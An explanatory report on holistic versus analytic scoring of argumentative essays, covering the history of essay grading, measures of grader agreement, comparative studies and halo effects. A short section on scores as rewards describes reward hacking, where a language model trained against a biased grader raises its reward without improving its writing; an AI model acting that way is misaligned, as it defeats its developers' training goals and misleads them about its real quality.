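# Holistic versus analytic scoring of argumentative essays

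## What are holistic and analytic scoring, and what problem were they meant to solve?

In holistic scoring, a grader gives an essay one score for its overall quality, while in analytic scoring, the grader gives separate scores on several criteria, such as reasoning, organization and grammar, and may combine them into a total. Examiners used analytic schemes in the first decades of the twentieth century, and holistic scoring in the strict sense dates from the 1930s. Writing assessors have disagreed ever since about which method produces more consistent scores and which captures more of what makes an essay good. The dispute now matters outside schools too, because developers train language models partly on the scores that graders, many of them also language models, give to the models' writing.

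### One short argument, scored both ways

Suppose a teacher asks whether voting should be compulsory, and a student hands in this:

> Voting should be compulsory. When only half the country votes, politicians look after the half that does, and those are mostly older and richer people. Some say that forcing people to vote takes away their freedom. But we already force people to pay taxes and sit on juries, and almost everybody accepts that. So compulsory voting does not take away anyone's freedom.

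A holistic grader using a six-point scale might give this a 4. The student takes a clear position, offers a real reason and raises an objection, but the reply to that objection is flawed. Taxes and jury service do limit people's freedom, and most people accept them because they think the limit is worth it. The comparison could support the claim that compulsory voting is a justified restriction, but the student concludes that it is no restriction at all. The grader weighs all this in a minute or so, perhaps missing some of it, and records a single score.

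An analytic grader with four criteria on the same six-point scale might give 5 for the clarity of the position, 4 for the supporting reason, 2 for the reply to the objection and 5 for the wording. The total is 16 out of 24, an average of 4, so here the two methods give the same score. If the teacher thinks that answering objections is the point of the exercise and counts that criterion double, the average drops to 3.6, and the scores differ. Someone has to choose these weights before an analytic total can be interpreted. A holistic grader weighs the criteria implicitly while reading, possibly in a different way from one essay to the next.

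The student can see from the analytic grader's 2 where the trouble lies. Park, in *Scoring Procedures for Assessing Writing*, a short overview for people who test second-language writers, notes that two essays can earn the same holistic score with quite different strengths and weaknesses. Park also thinks it is easier to train graders on analytic scales, since inexperienced graders can look at one feature at a time. Analytic scoring takes longer, however, because the grader makes several decisions per essay instead of one. Critics whom Park cites add that good writing is more than a collection of separate skills, and that a grader's score on one criterion may influence the scores on the others, which is known as the halo effect.

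### Methods in between

Specialists define holistic scoring differently. Park reserves the term for graders who work from a rubric, a written guide that describes each score level (usually 4 to 10), and calls the same practice without a rubric "general impression marking". Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, an annotated history of the method, care less about the rubric and more about the number of readers. For them, holistic scoring requires a single mark for the whole essay, an effort to apply the scale consistently, and a final score that draws on at least two independent ratings. By that standard, a teacher who grades a stack of papers alone is not doing holistic scoring, even if each paper gets a single overall grade. Both definitions require a single score for the whole essay, which distinguishes holistic from analytic scoring.

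Several hybrids fall near the boundary between holistic and analytic scoring. In what Haswell and Elliot call trait-informed scoring, graders keep a short list of criteria in view and then decide on one overall score. For example, a 1969 study of student writing at the City University of New York used a grid of five criteria (ideas, organization, sentence structure, wording, and mechanics) with three levels for each. The method is holistic if graders reach the final score by judgment, but analytic if they score each criterion and add up the results, whatever the testing program calls it.

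In primary-trait scoring, the grader instead gives one score for only the quality that the assignment is meant to bring out. If the voting assignment were an exercise in answering objections, the student above would get a 2, and the clear opening and tidy sentences would not count. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a recurring survey of what American pupils can do, added primary-trait scores to its holistic ones in 1973–74 because an overall score gave so little information about pupils' strengths and weaknesses. Haswell and Elliot complain that people have used "holistic" for all of these procedures, although the reasoning behind them differs and sometimes conflicts. The complaint is fair, because the graders in a study of "holistic scoring" may have scored on a quick impression or just after working through a five-part checklist.

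### Competent readers, different grades

Holistic and analytic scoring both respond to inconsistent marking, a problem that arose with the first large written examinations. Harvard began to require a written entrance examination in English in 1874–75, and its examiners complained mostly about how badly the applicants wrote. According to *Large-Scale Writing Assessment Practices and the Influence of Objectivity*, a history of American testing, the more damaging discovery was how much teachers' marks varied. Standards differed between examiners, and even the same examiner's standards changed from one scoring session to the next.

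An early remedy was the composition scale. Milo Hillegas, a professor at Columbia University, published the first in 1912. It consisted of 21 sample compositions ordered from worst to best, most of them chosen from a collection of about 7,000. A teacher could compare a pupil's paper with the samples and give it the score of the closest match. Hillegas said the scale measured merit, which he defined as the quality that competent persons commonly take to be merit. The definition is circular, but it could still be useful in practice if competent persons agreed.

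In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) measured how much readers disagree when they grade student writing. They conducted the study at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops many of the exams that American colleges use for admission. They collected 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability and recruited 53 distinguished readers from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers graded on a nine-point scale. The researchers deliberately did not try to make them grade alike, because they wanted to see how opinions differ without such control.

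Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' scores was .31, where 1 means the scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means they have no such relation.

The often-quoted 94% figure depends partly on the size of the panel. With 53 readers, a few eccentric judgments per paper are enough to fill most of a nine-point scale, and a panel of five could not have produced such a spread. The correlation of .31 between readers does not depend on panel size in this way, and it is still low. Its square is about .10, so one reader's grades accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in another's.

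The researchers then looked for patterns in the disagreement using factor analysis, a technique that uses the correlations between every pair of readers to identify a small number of underlying dimensions that would explain who agrees with whom. More than half of the variability in the grades was random error or the personal taste of individual readers. The rest came from a substantial core of agreement about the general merit of the papers and from five "schools of thought", groups of readers who leaned the same way. Based on the readers' comments on the papers, the researchers named the five leanings ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. The largest group, sixteen of the 53 readers, leaned toward ideas. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so profession mattered less than one might expect.

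A paper with fresh ideas and poor spelling could get a high grade from one intelligent, careful reader and a low grade from another. The correlations cannot show which reader was right.

Haswell and Elliot emphasize that the five leanings were themselves correlated. When the ETS researchers examined those correlations, they found a single common factor, which Haswell and Elliot take as empirical support for the holistic score. In an earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) compared 20 readers on 38 essays and also found one large general factor, along with three weak groupings that they thought might be due to chance. The evidence for a common factor therefore seems stronger than the evidence for exactly five schools. But a common factor shows only that readers share something, which could be a sense of good writing or a liking for long papers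 or educated vocabulary. In 1961, even the common factor and the five schools together accounted for less than half of the variability.

The study thus offered some support for both holistic and analytic scoring. If readers share a sense of general merit, they can give each essay a single overall score, and averaging these scores evens out their quirks. If they also weigh five qualities differently, having them score each quality separately allows the weights to be fixed in advance.

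### How to measure agreement

Researchers measure agreement between graders in several ways, and the same two graders can agree well by one measure and poorly by another. Suppose two graders score ten essays on a six-point scale. The first gives 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6. The second, in the same order, gives 3, 3, 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 4, 6.

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays on which the two scores are identical, here six out of ten. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high, because two graders who give almost every essay a 4 will match most of the time even without reading the essays.

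*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. It estimates how often two graders would match if each assigned scores at random but used each score as often as they do now, then measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieve. In the example, random matching would produce 26% agreement, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about .46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Plain kappa treats all mismatches equally, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 6.

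*Quadratic weighted kappa* weights each mismatch by the square of its size, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. In the example, the average squared gap is 0.4, and random matching would produce an average of 2.4, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.4, or .83.

*Correlation* measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Here it is also .83. It ignores any constant difference in severity, which becomes clear if the second grader marks every one of the ten essays a point lower:

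| Measure | Original scores | Second grader one point stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | .46 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | .83 | .59 |
| Correlation | .83 | .83 |

The two graders still put the essays in nearly the same order, so their correlation does not change, while plain kappa falls to the level of chance. The correlation is more relevant for choosing the best ten essays out of a hundred, but it can be very misleading for deciding who passes at a fixed mark.

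Agreement between graders is one part of *reliability*, which is how far scores would repeat with another grader, on another occasion, or with another essay by the same writer. The writer is a large source of variation. Paul Diederich, who led the 1961 study, had earlier been an examiner at the University of Chicago. Haswell and Elliot report that he found in 1943 that a quarter of the students there got a different score on a second essay written three weeks later. No grading method can remove this variation, but scores are more reliable when each student writes a second essay. Douglas Finlayson, who studied twelve-year-olds in Edinburgh in 1951, estimated a reliability of .79 for one essay with three examiners and .88 if each child wrote two.

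Adding graders increases reliability by a predictable amount. If single graders correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With the correlation of .31 from the 1961 study, the average of two graders has a reliability of about .47, of four about .64, and of ten about .82. Ten graders who hardly agree with one another can therefore produce a fairly reliable average score, but each essay has to be read ten times.

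*Validity* is how well a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A count of spelling mistakes is almost perfectly reliable but nearly worthless as a measure of how well someone argues. Classical measurement theory treats reliability as a precondition of validity, since a score that changes with every reader cannot track anything in the essay. In the United States, this reasoning favored standardized tests, which could deliver the consistency that essay grading lacked. *Large-Scale Writing Assessment Practices and the Influence of Objectivity* reports that research on grading actual writing nearly stopped in about 1930. The College Board, whose examinations many American colleges use for admission, came to test English composition with grammar questions that required no writing.

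### From pooled readers to criterion scores

The revival of essay scoring began in Britain with pooling, which combines several readers' marks for the same essay. Around 1934 Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten experienced teachers score 75 school essays by impression on a hundred-point scale. The same teachers then scored 75 comparable essays on an analytic scale, with separate marks for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling, and handwriting. Cyril Burt, the psychologist who supplied the statistics, showed that the summed impressions were more reliable than any one reader's mark. In the spring of 1940 R. K. Robertson, chief examiner for the county of Devon, used pooling in the examination for secondary school. About 2,500 children wrote an essay, four teachers read each one quickly and independently, and Robertson averaged their marks on a 13-point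 scale. His successor, Stephen Wiseman, published an account of the system in 1949. He preferred general impression for selecting pupils but granted that analytic marking had obvious advantages for teaching them. The Devon method did not spread nationally, and most British examinations came to use one marker with an analytic scheme.

In the United States, Diederich took a different approach at Chicago from 1943. Two readers first marked the same few papers and compared results, then graded independently on agreed standards and reread together any paper on which they differed. He estimated that once readers had settled on common standards, only about one paper in ten or twelve would need rereading. In 1950 Ann Coward of ETS compared "atomistic" with "wholistic" scoring, perhaps the first published use of "wholistic" for essays. The method still had to be shown to work for a national examination.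 In December 1963 the College Board put a 20-minute essay into its English Composition Test. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) records that 145 readers scored the essays of some 80,000 candidates in a week, and that the reported score was the sum of two readings.

Holistic scoring spread quickly in the United States from about 1975 to 1990, as state governments began to demand evidence of what schools achieved. By 1980 at least 24 states were assessing pupils' writing, most of them with holistically scored samples. The method gained a reputation as the fairest and most efficient way to assess writing, according to Haswell and Elliot's *Early holistic scoring of writing* (2019). Universities used it to place students in writing courses and to decide who could leave them.

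Diederich, who had set up the Chicago system, also created the best-known analytic scale of the period. In 1966 he turned the results of the ETS study into a scale for schoolteachers, who scored eight criteria on five points each, then weighted and summed the scores. Researchers used the "Diederich scale" widely for more than two decades, but Haswell (2014) argues in *Paul B. Diederich?* that they misread its purpose. Diederich wanted to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for working out their disagreements, in place of what he called the "blur" of general impressions, and did not intend the scale for giving a paper a single total.

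Haswell traces the "profile" scores that tests of English as a second language adopted in the 1980s, which report several criteria side by side, directly to this scale. Park explains why language testers in particular wanted them. A learner may organize an argument well but use weak grammar, or write correct sentences that don't develop an argument, and a single score hides the difference. Native speakers have uneven profiles too, but second-language writers are more likely to have strongly uneven ones.

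### Scores as rewards

Graders' scores are also used to train language models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an essay, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that essays like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call this score the reward. The grader is usually another model, because people are too slow to read the thousands of essays that training requires. Developers can ask the grader for one overall score, or they can have it judge the essay on each of several criteria and use a formula to combine the verdicts into one number, which is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. Since the algorithm needs a single number, the analytic approach requires someone to choose weights, as the teacher did with the voting essay. The disagreement that Diederich and his colleagues measured also does more harm in training. Random error in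 the scores slows training but roughly cancels out over many essays, whereas a consistent bias does not. A model trained against a grader that mainly rewards wording will learn to polish its wording, and it may find ways to raise the reward without improving the essay, which is called reward hacking. An overall score hides such a bias, while separate criteria reveal part of it and give the model specific targets.

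## Do graders agree more when they score each criterion separately?

Direct comparisons do not consistently show that graders agree more when they score each criterion separately. Writing assessors have often expected analytic scoring to improve agreement, since a grader who must give separate scores for grammar, content and organization has less freedom to focus on a favorite quality. Some researchers found closer agreement with analytic scoring and others with holistic scoring. The most relevant comparison, which used argumentative essays, found almost equal agreement with the two methods. The studies' designs also vary so much that some do not really compare holistic with analytic scoring.

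### The same graders scoring the same essays twice

Han and Huang (2017), in *Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment*, had ten university teachers in Turkey score 36 argumentative essays by undergraduates learning English as a foreign language. The students had written for 45 minutes on a single prompt. The graders first gave each essay one overall score out of ten, using a rubric that covered grammar, content, organization, style and mechanics. Three weeks later they scored the same essays on each of those five criteria separately, for a weighted total out of ten (30% for grammar, 20% each for content and organization, 15% each for style and mechanics). Nobody told the graders that they had seen the essays before. They had about 25 minutes of training before each round.

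Han and Huang analyzed the scores with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source. When every grader scores every essay, there are three sources. The first is that some essays get higher scores than others from the graders as a group. The second is that some graders are stricter than others on every essay. The third is disagreement about particular essays, as when one grader puts essay 7 above essay 12 and another does the reverse, mixed with random error such as a lapse of attention.

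| Source of variation in scores | Holistic | Analytic |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Differences in graders' severity | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| Disagreement about particular essays, and random error | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The percentage of score variation that comes from differences between essays is also the reliability of one grader's score, which is .43 for holistic and .41 for analytic scoring. Averaging over more graders shrinks the other two sources of variation, so reliability rises. Han and Huang calculated reliabilities of .75 for holistic and .73 for analytic scoring with four graders, and .88 and .87 with the ten they had. Researchers call this calculation a decision study because testing programs can use the predicted reliabilities to decide how many graders to hire.

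The two methods were nearly equally reliable. With analytic scoring, the graders were closer in severity but disagreed more about which essays were better. If the scores are used only to rank the essays, the calculation can ignore differences in severity, and one grader's reliability is then about .52 for holistic scoring and .45 for analytic. These are rough estimates from ten graders, eight of whom regularly used holistic scoring in their own work. The teachers who supplied the essays also chose papers of high, medium and low quality, and this spread makes both methods look more reliable than they would on an ordinary class.

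An earlier study with a similar design, Barkaoui's *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (2007), found higher agreement between graders with holistic scoring. Four teachers in Tunisia scored 24 essays, first on a holistic scale and then on several criteria. Four graders are too few to settle much, but according to Han and Huang, Barkaoui found the same in 2008 with 31 novice and 29 experienced graders, who each scored 24 essays. In that study, however, analytic scoring made individual graders more consistent with themselves, especially the novices. Perhaps a list of criteria helps each grader read essays more consistently without making different graders read them more alike.

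Kayapınar (2014), in *Measuring Essay Assessment*, looked at this self-consistency in more detail. Ten experienced graders scored 44 essays on whether university students should be free to choose their own courses. They scored the whole set six times, ten weeks apart: twice by general impression with no written guide, twice with a checklist and twice with an analytic scale. The median correlation between a grader's two rounds of scores was .49 for general impression, .85 for the checklist and .72 for the analytic scale. Individual graders varied widely. One grader's two rounds of analytic scoring had a correlation of .02, so the first round was almost no help in predicting the second. Kayapınar classes the checklist as holistic scoring, although it lists separate items, so the results do not favor either method. They suggest that graders are more consistent with a written guide than without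 one.

*Investigating the quality of a high-stakes EFL writing assessment procedure* (Sarı, 2024) tested the arrangement many Turkish universities use, in which one grader gives one holistic score to one essay. Ten instructors with at least ten years' experience scored 32 essays, half of them narratives and half opinion essays, first holistically and three weeks later analytically. Sarı concluded that the usual arrangement is not reliable enough for sound decisions about students. She had kept only essays that two independent readers both rated high or both rated low, which should have made agreement easier.

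### Different graders for each method

Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, divided 31 teachers in Istanbul, most of them new to the job and none trained in essay grading, into holistic and analytic graders. Two graders scored each of 344 essays. The students had chosen among four topics, one of which called for an argument. Analytic graders gave one to three points on each of eight criteria, such as the introduction, thesis statement and use of examples, for a maximum of 24. Holistic graders also scored out of 24, but without a written rubric. The rank correlation between the two graders was .78 when both scored holistically, .68 when both scored analytically, and .60 when they used different methods.

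Agreement was .78 for holistic pairs and .68 for analytic pairs, although Çetin had expected the analytic pairs to agree most. This gap could easily be due to chance, since the holistic pairs scored 64 essays and the analytic pairs a different set of 138 (a standard test gives a p-value of about .2). Mixed pairs, in which one grader used each method, agreed less (.60), and the gap between them and the holistic pairs is harder to attribute to chance. A testing program should at least avoid giving one essay to two graders who use different methods.

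The best-known result in favor of analytic scoring comes from a Swedish study of a different procedure, grading each assignment separately. In *Analytic or Holistic*, Jönsson and Balan (2018) randomly assigned 24 teachers to two groups, which graded the same work by four twelve-year-olds learning English. Each child had written a biography, an argumentative text about food waste, a description of what a friend should be like, and a text message. The holistic group read all sixteen pieces at once and gave each child a final grade. The "analytic" group received the assignments one at a time over a semester, graded each one, and used those grades to decide on the final grade.

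Agreement on the final grades was 66% in the analytic group (kappa .60) and 46% in the holistic group (kappa .41). Teachers in both groups ranked the children in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of .97 and .94, so they mainly disagreed about where the boundaries between grades lay. None of them scored separate criteria such as reasoning or grammar. In this report's terms, the analytic group scored four pieces holistically and combined the results. The experiment suggests that teachers agree more when they score a mixed body of work one piece at a time, but it used only four children's work and is weak evidence about splitting a single essay into criteria.

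The same group ran a larger experiment with 74 teachers, who graded either English or mathematics (Jönsson, Balan and Hartell, 2021, *Analytic or holistic*). Teachers again agreed more when they graded analytically. The effect was statistically significant in English and weaker in mathematics. However, teachers who graded holistically referred to the grading criteria more often when they justified their grades, while those who graded analytically tended to cite grade levels without saying which criteria they meant.

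Two more recent comparisons had different results. Sarı reports that Liu and Huang (2020) found analytic scoring more reliable in a standardized English test in China. Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, compared the methods on British undergraduates' essays over four years. Two assessors read each essay, and each gave it both a holistic and an analytic score. They used a holistic guide for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. The holistic and analytic scores did not differ significantly, whichever guide the assessor had. Experienced assessors came closer to the final awarded grade than inexperienced ones did.

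That study is less conclusive than its title. An assessor who gives an essay two scores will tend to keep them consistent, so similar scores are unsurprising and don't show that two assessors agree. Closeness to the final grade is also a questionable measure if the assessors' marks helped determine that grade, because a senior assessor may have had more influence on it. Experience probably matters, but perhaps less than these figures suggest.

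### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict partly because they gave graders different guidance. Çetin's holistic graders had only their own idea of a good essay, whereas Han and Huang's had a rubric with the same five criteria as the analytic one. Training varied even more, from none in Çetin's study to about 80 hours per grader in a German study discussed below. Han and Huang suspect that training explains why their two methods gave similar results. The scoring method may matter less once graders have discussed sample essays and settled their differences. Han and Huang also report a 2009 study by Knoch in which ten experienced graders were more reliable with detailed descriptions of each level than with sparse ones. Analytic rubrics often contain more detail than holistic ones, so an advantage for analytic scoring may sometimes come from better instructions rather than from scoring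 each criterion separately.

The order of scoring is another problem. Han and Huang, Barkaoui, and Sarı all had their graders score holistically first and analytically afterwards. By the second round the graders had more practice, which could improve the analytic scores. They may also have remembered some essays, in which case their analytic scores would partly repeat their earlier overall impressions. Using separate graders for each method avoids this, but the graders in one group may happen to be more alike than those in the other. A better design would have the same graders use both methods, with half of them starting with each.

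Scale length affects the figures too. Graders match more often on a yes/no question than on a five-point scale, even if they judge equally well, because there are fewer ways to differ. Counting near misses as agreement raises the figure further. Bang (2013), in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*, examined a system in which trained American teachers give each paper a holistic score and six criterion scores, all from 1 to 6. In more than 9,000 papers with two graders, scores were identical or one point apart 89% to 93% of the time, depending on the criterion. If two graders assigned scores at random, with 30% of papers getting a 3, 30% a 4, 15% each a 2 and a 5, and 5% each a 1 and a 6, they would agree on 62% of papers by the same definition. The teachers did much better than chance, but by less than a figure of 90% suggests.

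### One score against a total of many

The German study shows why it matters whether researchers measure agreement on a single criterion or on the total score. In *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, Schipolowski and Böhme (2016) used short texts that 1,365 eighth-graders wrote in their language of schooling, on four persuasive and three informative tasks. One group of seven graders gave each text an overall score on a five-level scale. Another group of seven answered 14 yes/no questions about each text, covering points such as spelling, text structure and whether the pupil had included the main arguments. For each task, two graders from the same group independently scored between 180 and 210 texts.

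The holistic graders gave identical scores to 57% of the texts in the median task, while the analytic graders matched on 83% of their yes/no decisions. Correcting for chance agreement reverses the order. The holistic scores had a median reliability of .69 (the share of variation that comes from the texts), while the single criteria had an average kappa of .46, a comparable measure for yes/no decisions. When Schipolowski and Böhme added up the 14 criteria, the reliability of the total was .73. Holistic scores were therefore more reliable than single criteria but slightly less reliable than the analytic total.

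A total is more reliable than the individual scores in it because their errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier to explain how ten readers who barely agree can produce a fairly reliable average, describes how much they cancel. Each score can be treated as the average score that similar graders would give the essay, plus an error particular to this grader and this essay. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the first part. If both parts have a variance of 1, a single score has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1) = .50.

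Averaging the ratings of two independent graders leaves the first part unchanged but halves the error variance, so reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = .67. With four graders, the error variance falls to a quarter and reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = .80. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answers without requiring the variances. Han and Huang's predictions also fit the formula, with reliability rising from .43 for one grader to .75 for four and .88 for ten.

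The errors cancel like this only if they are independent. A grader who is tired, or irritated by the opening sentence of the compulsory-voting essay, may mark it down on all four criteria, and averaging cannot remove an error that is present in every score. If half of the error variance is shared in this way, that half stays at 0.5 however many criteria there are, and only the other half shrinks. The average of four criterion scores then has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = .62, compared with .80 for four independent graders.

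| Number of scores averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score each from independent graders | .50 | .67 | .80 | 1.00 |
| Criterion scores from one grader, half of the error shared | .50 | .57 | .62 | .67 |
| Criterion scores from one grader, three quarters of the error shared | .50 | .53 | .55 | .57 |

If half of the error is shared across criteria, one grader who scored an unlimited number of criteria would be no more reliable than two graders who each gave a single overall score. The proportions in the table are invented, and the calculation assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality. The pattern holds for any proportion of shared error.

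This is easy to miss because one grader's criterion scores usually look very consistent with each other. In the example with half of the error shared, any two criterion scores from the same grader would correlate at .75, because both reflect the essay's merit and the grader's mood. Putting that .75 into the Spearman–Brown formula would give a reliability of .92 for the four-score total instead of the true .62, because the formula would treat the effect of the grader's mood as a property of the essay.

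Schipolowski and Böhme's figures show a shortfall of this sort. Fourteen independent ratings with a reliability of .46 each would give a total with a reliability of .92, but the actual total reached only .73. Part of the gap arises because the criteria measure different qualities, such as spelling and argument. Shared error probably accounts for some of the rest, and the scoring rules caused some of that error. If a grader decided that a pupil had misunderstood the task, the text automatically failed the other content criteria as well. One disagreement about comprehension could thus produce five, and the total for the five content criteria had a reliability of .60 instead of the .81 that the formula predicts. By the same formula, adding a second holistic grader would have raised the holistic reliability from .69 to about .82, which is more than one grader achieved with 14 separate decisions.

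The evidence suggests that one grader's analytic total is about as reliable as the same grader's holistic score when both methods come with a rubric and some training. Scores on single criteria tend to be less reliable. Adding a second independent grader improves reliability more than adding criteria does. These conclusions are tentative because most of the studies are small and concern people writing in a foreign language. Only Han and Huang used argumentative essays alone, though Kayapınar's opinion prompt comes close. The German, Swedish and Istanbul studies included other kinds of writing as well as argument. Han and Huang's analytic total also gave more weight to grammar than to content.

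### Agreeing on the wrong score

All of these figures measure agreement, and graders can agree on a score that is wrong. The calculation above counts whatever the graders have in common as reliable, including their shared mistakes. If two graders both overlook the flaw in the compulsory-voting student's reply and give it a 5, they agree perfectly. If a hundred graders made the same mistake, the 5 would count as extremely reliable even though it was wrong.

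Bang cites a 1984 study of College Board essays in which overall organization and length best predicted the holistic scores of 20 English professors. Longer essays may well be better on average. But if the professors also liked length for its own sake, that preference would have raised their agreement, and adding more professors would only have made the bias more stable. Scoring each criterion separately offers limited protection, because graders can all favor longer essays on every criterion.

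A testing program that selects criteria for agreement can also lose important ones. Schipolowski and Böhme left vocabulary and a quality specific to each task out of their later analyses of the persuasive tasks because graders agreed on them too poorly. In some tasks, that quality was whether the pupil had anticipated a counter-argument. Nearly all the persuasive texts got the same verdict on the task-specific quality, and kappa is then very sensitive to a few mismatches. For example, if two graders each fail 95% of the texts, they will match on about 90% by chance, so even 93% agreement yields a kappa of only .26. Dropping such a criterion makes sense for a statistical model of pupils' writing, but in a test of argument it could mean no longer scoring whether the writer has considered what an opponent would say.

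## Do separate scores measure separate qualities or one overall impression?

Criterion scores reflect both an essay's separate qualities and the grader's overall impression, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributes. When one grader scores an essay on several criteria, the scores tend to rise and fall together. Good essays are often good in several ways, but a general impression can also influence every score. In the most informative experiment, scores on four criteria were more alike when the same grader gave all four than when each grader scored only one. But even the separate graders' scores distinguished at most two qualities. The essays were explanatory and written by seventh-graders, so the result may not hold for argumentative essays.

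### True and illusory halo

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. Army officers had rated their subordinates on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, with instructions to judge each quality independently. Thorndike thought the officers had instead decided whether a man was good or poor in general and adjusted the separate ratings to match. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) quotes his description of "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole". An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at .51 with physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character.

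The figure for physique suggests bias, because there is little reason to expect the cleverer cadets to be so much better built. Correlated scores are less clearly a sign of bias in essay grading, because a student who reads a lot may spell, organize and reason better than other students. Even a grader who judged each quality perfectly would then produce correlated scores. Psychologists call similarity between criterion scores *true halo* when it arises because the qualities really do go together, and *illusory halo* when it comes from the grader. The distinction goes back at least to 1939, when Bingham published *Halo, Invalid and Valid*.

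Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe three ways illusory halo can arise, all of which could affect the compulsory-voting essay's scores. A grader might like the confident opening and score everything generously. One conspicuous feature, such as the faulty reply to the objection, might lower the other scores. Or the grader might be unsure how "clarity of the position" differs from "wording" and give both the same score.

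### Why a high correlation cannot tell them apart

Suppose a grader scores many essays on reasoning and organization. Each score is the sum of three independent parts: the quality itself, the grader's impression of the essay, and random error. The impression here means only the part of the grader's reaction that has no basis in either quality, and it adds the same amount to both scores. The correlation between the two scores is then

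(variance of quality × correlation between the qualities + variance of impression) / total variance.

Three very different situations can produce the same correlation. The numbers are invented:

| | Only true halo | Both kinds | Only illusory halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the quality itself | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Variance from the grader's impression | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Variance from random error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
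| Correlation between the qualities in the essays | .75 | .50 | 0 |
| **Correlation between one grader's two scores** | .60 | .60 | .60 |
| **Correlation when a different grader gives each score** | .60 | .20 | 0 |

When one grader scores both reasoning and organization, the scores correlate at .60 in every column, whether the two qualities are closely related or unrelated. Having a different grader score each criterion distinguishes the three cases, because one grader's liking for the opening sentence cannot affect another grader's score. Any remaining correlation comes from the essays themselves or from a bias the graders share, such as a liking for long essays.

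### Six groups of graders, 2,000 essays

Lai and her colleagues at Pearson, a large education and testing company, made this comparison using 2,000 responses to an expository prompt for seventh-graders. They formed six groups of 40 graders. Four groups scored one criterion each: development of ideas, organization, voice (how expressive the writing is) or conventions (such as grammar and spelling). A fifth group scored all four criteria, and a sixth gave a holistic score. All scores ran from 0 to 3. Before starting, each grader had to match expert scores exactly at least 80% of the time on two of three sets of essays. Two randomly chosen graders from each group scored each response, and the researchers added the two scores.

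The table gives the correlations between criteria. The last column contains the researchers' estimates of what the separate graders' correlations would be without random error.

| Pair of criteria | Separate graders | Same graders for both | Separate graders, random error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | .56 | .73 | .82 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 | .87 |
| Organization and voice | .63 | .75 | .99 |
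| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 | .62 |
| Organization and conventions | .52 | .65 | .83 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 | .81 |

Every correlation between criteria was higher when the same graders scored both, with an average of .67 compared with .54 for separate graders. Lai and colleagues estimated that 16% to 24% of the same-grader correlations may be inflation. About four-fifths of the average correlation therefore remained when no grader could carry an impression from one criterion to the next.

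The graders who scored everything gave organization scores that correlated more strongly with their own voice scores (.75) than with the organization scores of graders who specialized in organization (.65).

The reliabilities confirm that these graders' errors were not independent. If the random errors in two scores are independent, the scores cannot correlate by more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the group that scored everything, one grader's reliability was .48 for organization and .39 for voice. The Spearman–Brown formula raises these to about .65 and .56 for a pair of graders, so the limit is √(.65 × .56), or about .60. The correlation between the two scores was .75, so the graders must have made some of the same errors on both criteria. Part of this shared error could be strictness, since a strict grader lowers all four scores of every essay. Strictness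 still counts as illusory halo because it comes from the grader, but it involves no impression of the particular essay.

Lai and colleagues did not assign graders to the groups at random, and the groups differed in age, which weakens the comparison. The groups were similar, however, in how often graders matched the experts and one another, so a difference in skill probably does not explain the result.

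### How many qualities can the scores distinguish?

Lai and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis to test how many underlying qualities the scores reflected. They included only the single-criterion and holistic scores, which this kind of halo could not affect. In this method, researchers propose a set of qualities, specify which scores depend on each, and calculate the correlations that would result. If the scores reflected only general writing ability, for example, development and organization should correlate only as much as their shared dependence on that ability implies. A higher correlation would count against the proposal. Adding qualities nearly always brings the predicted correlations closer to the observed ones, so researchers use statistics that penalize complicated proposals.

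Lai and colleagues compared models with one, two, four and five qualities. One statistical measure favored a four-quality model, while another favored one or two qualities. In the four-quality model, however, organization and voice correlated at .99, so the graders' scores barely distinguished them. Lai and colleagues concluded that the scores distinguished at most two qualities, conventions and a general writing ability that covered everything else. Even these two correlated at .85. Their later article, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (2015), reaches the same conclusion.

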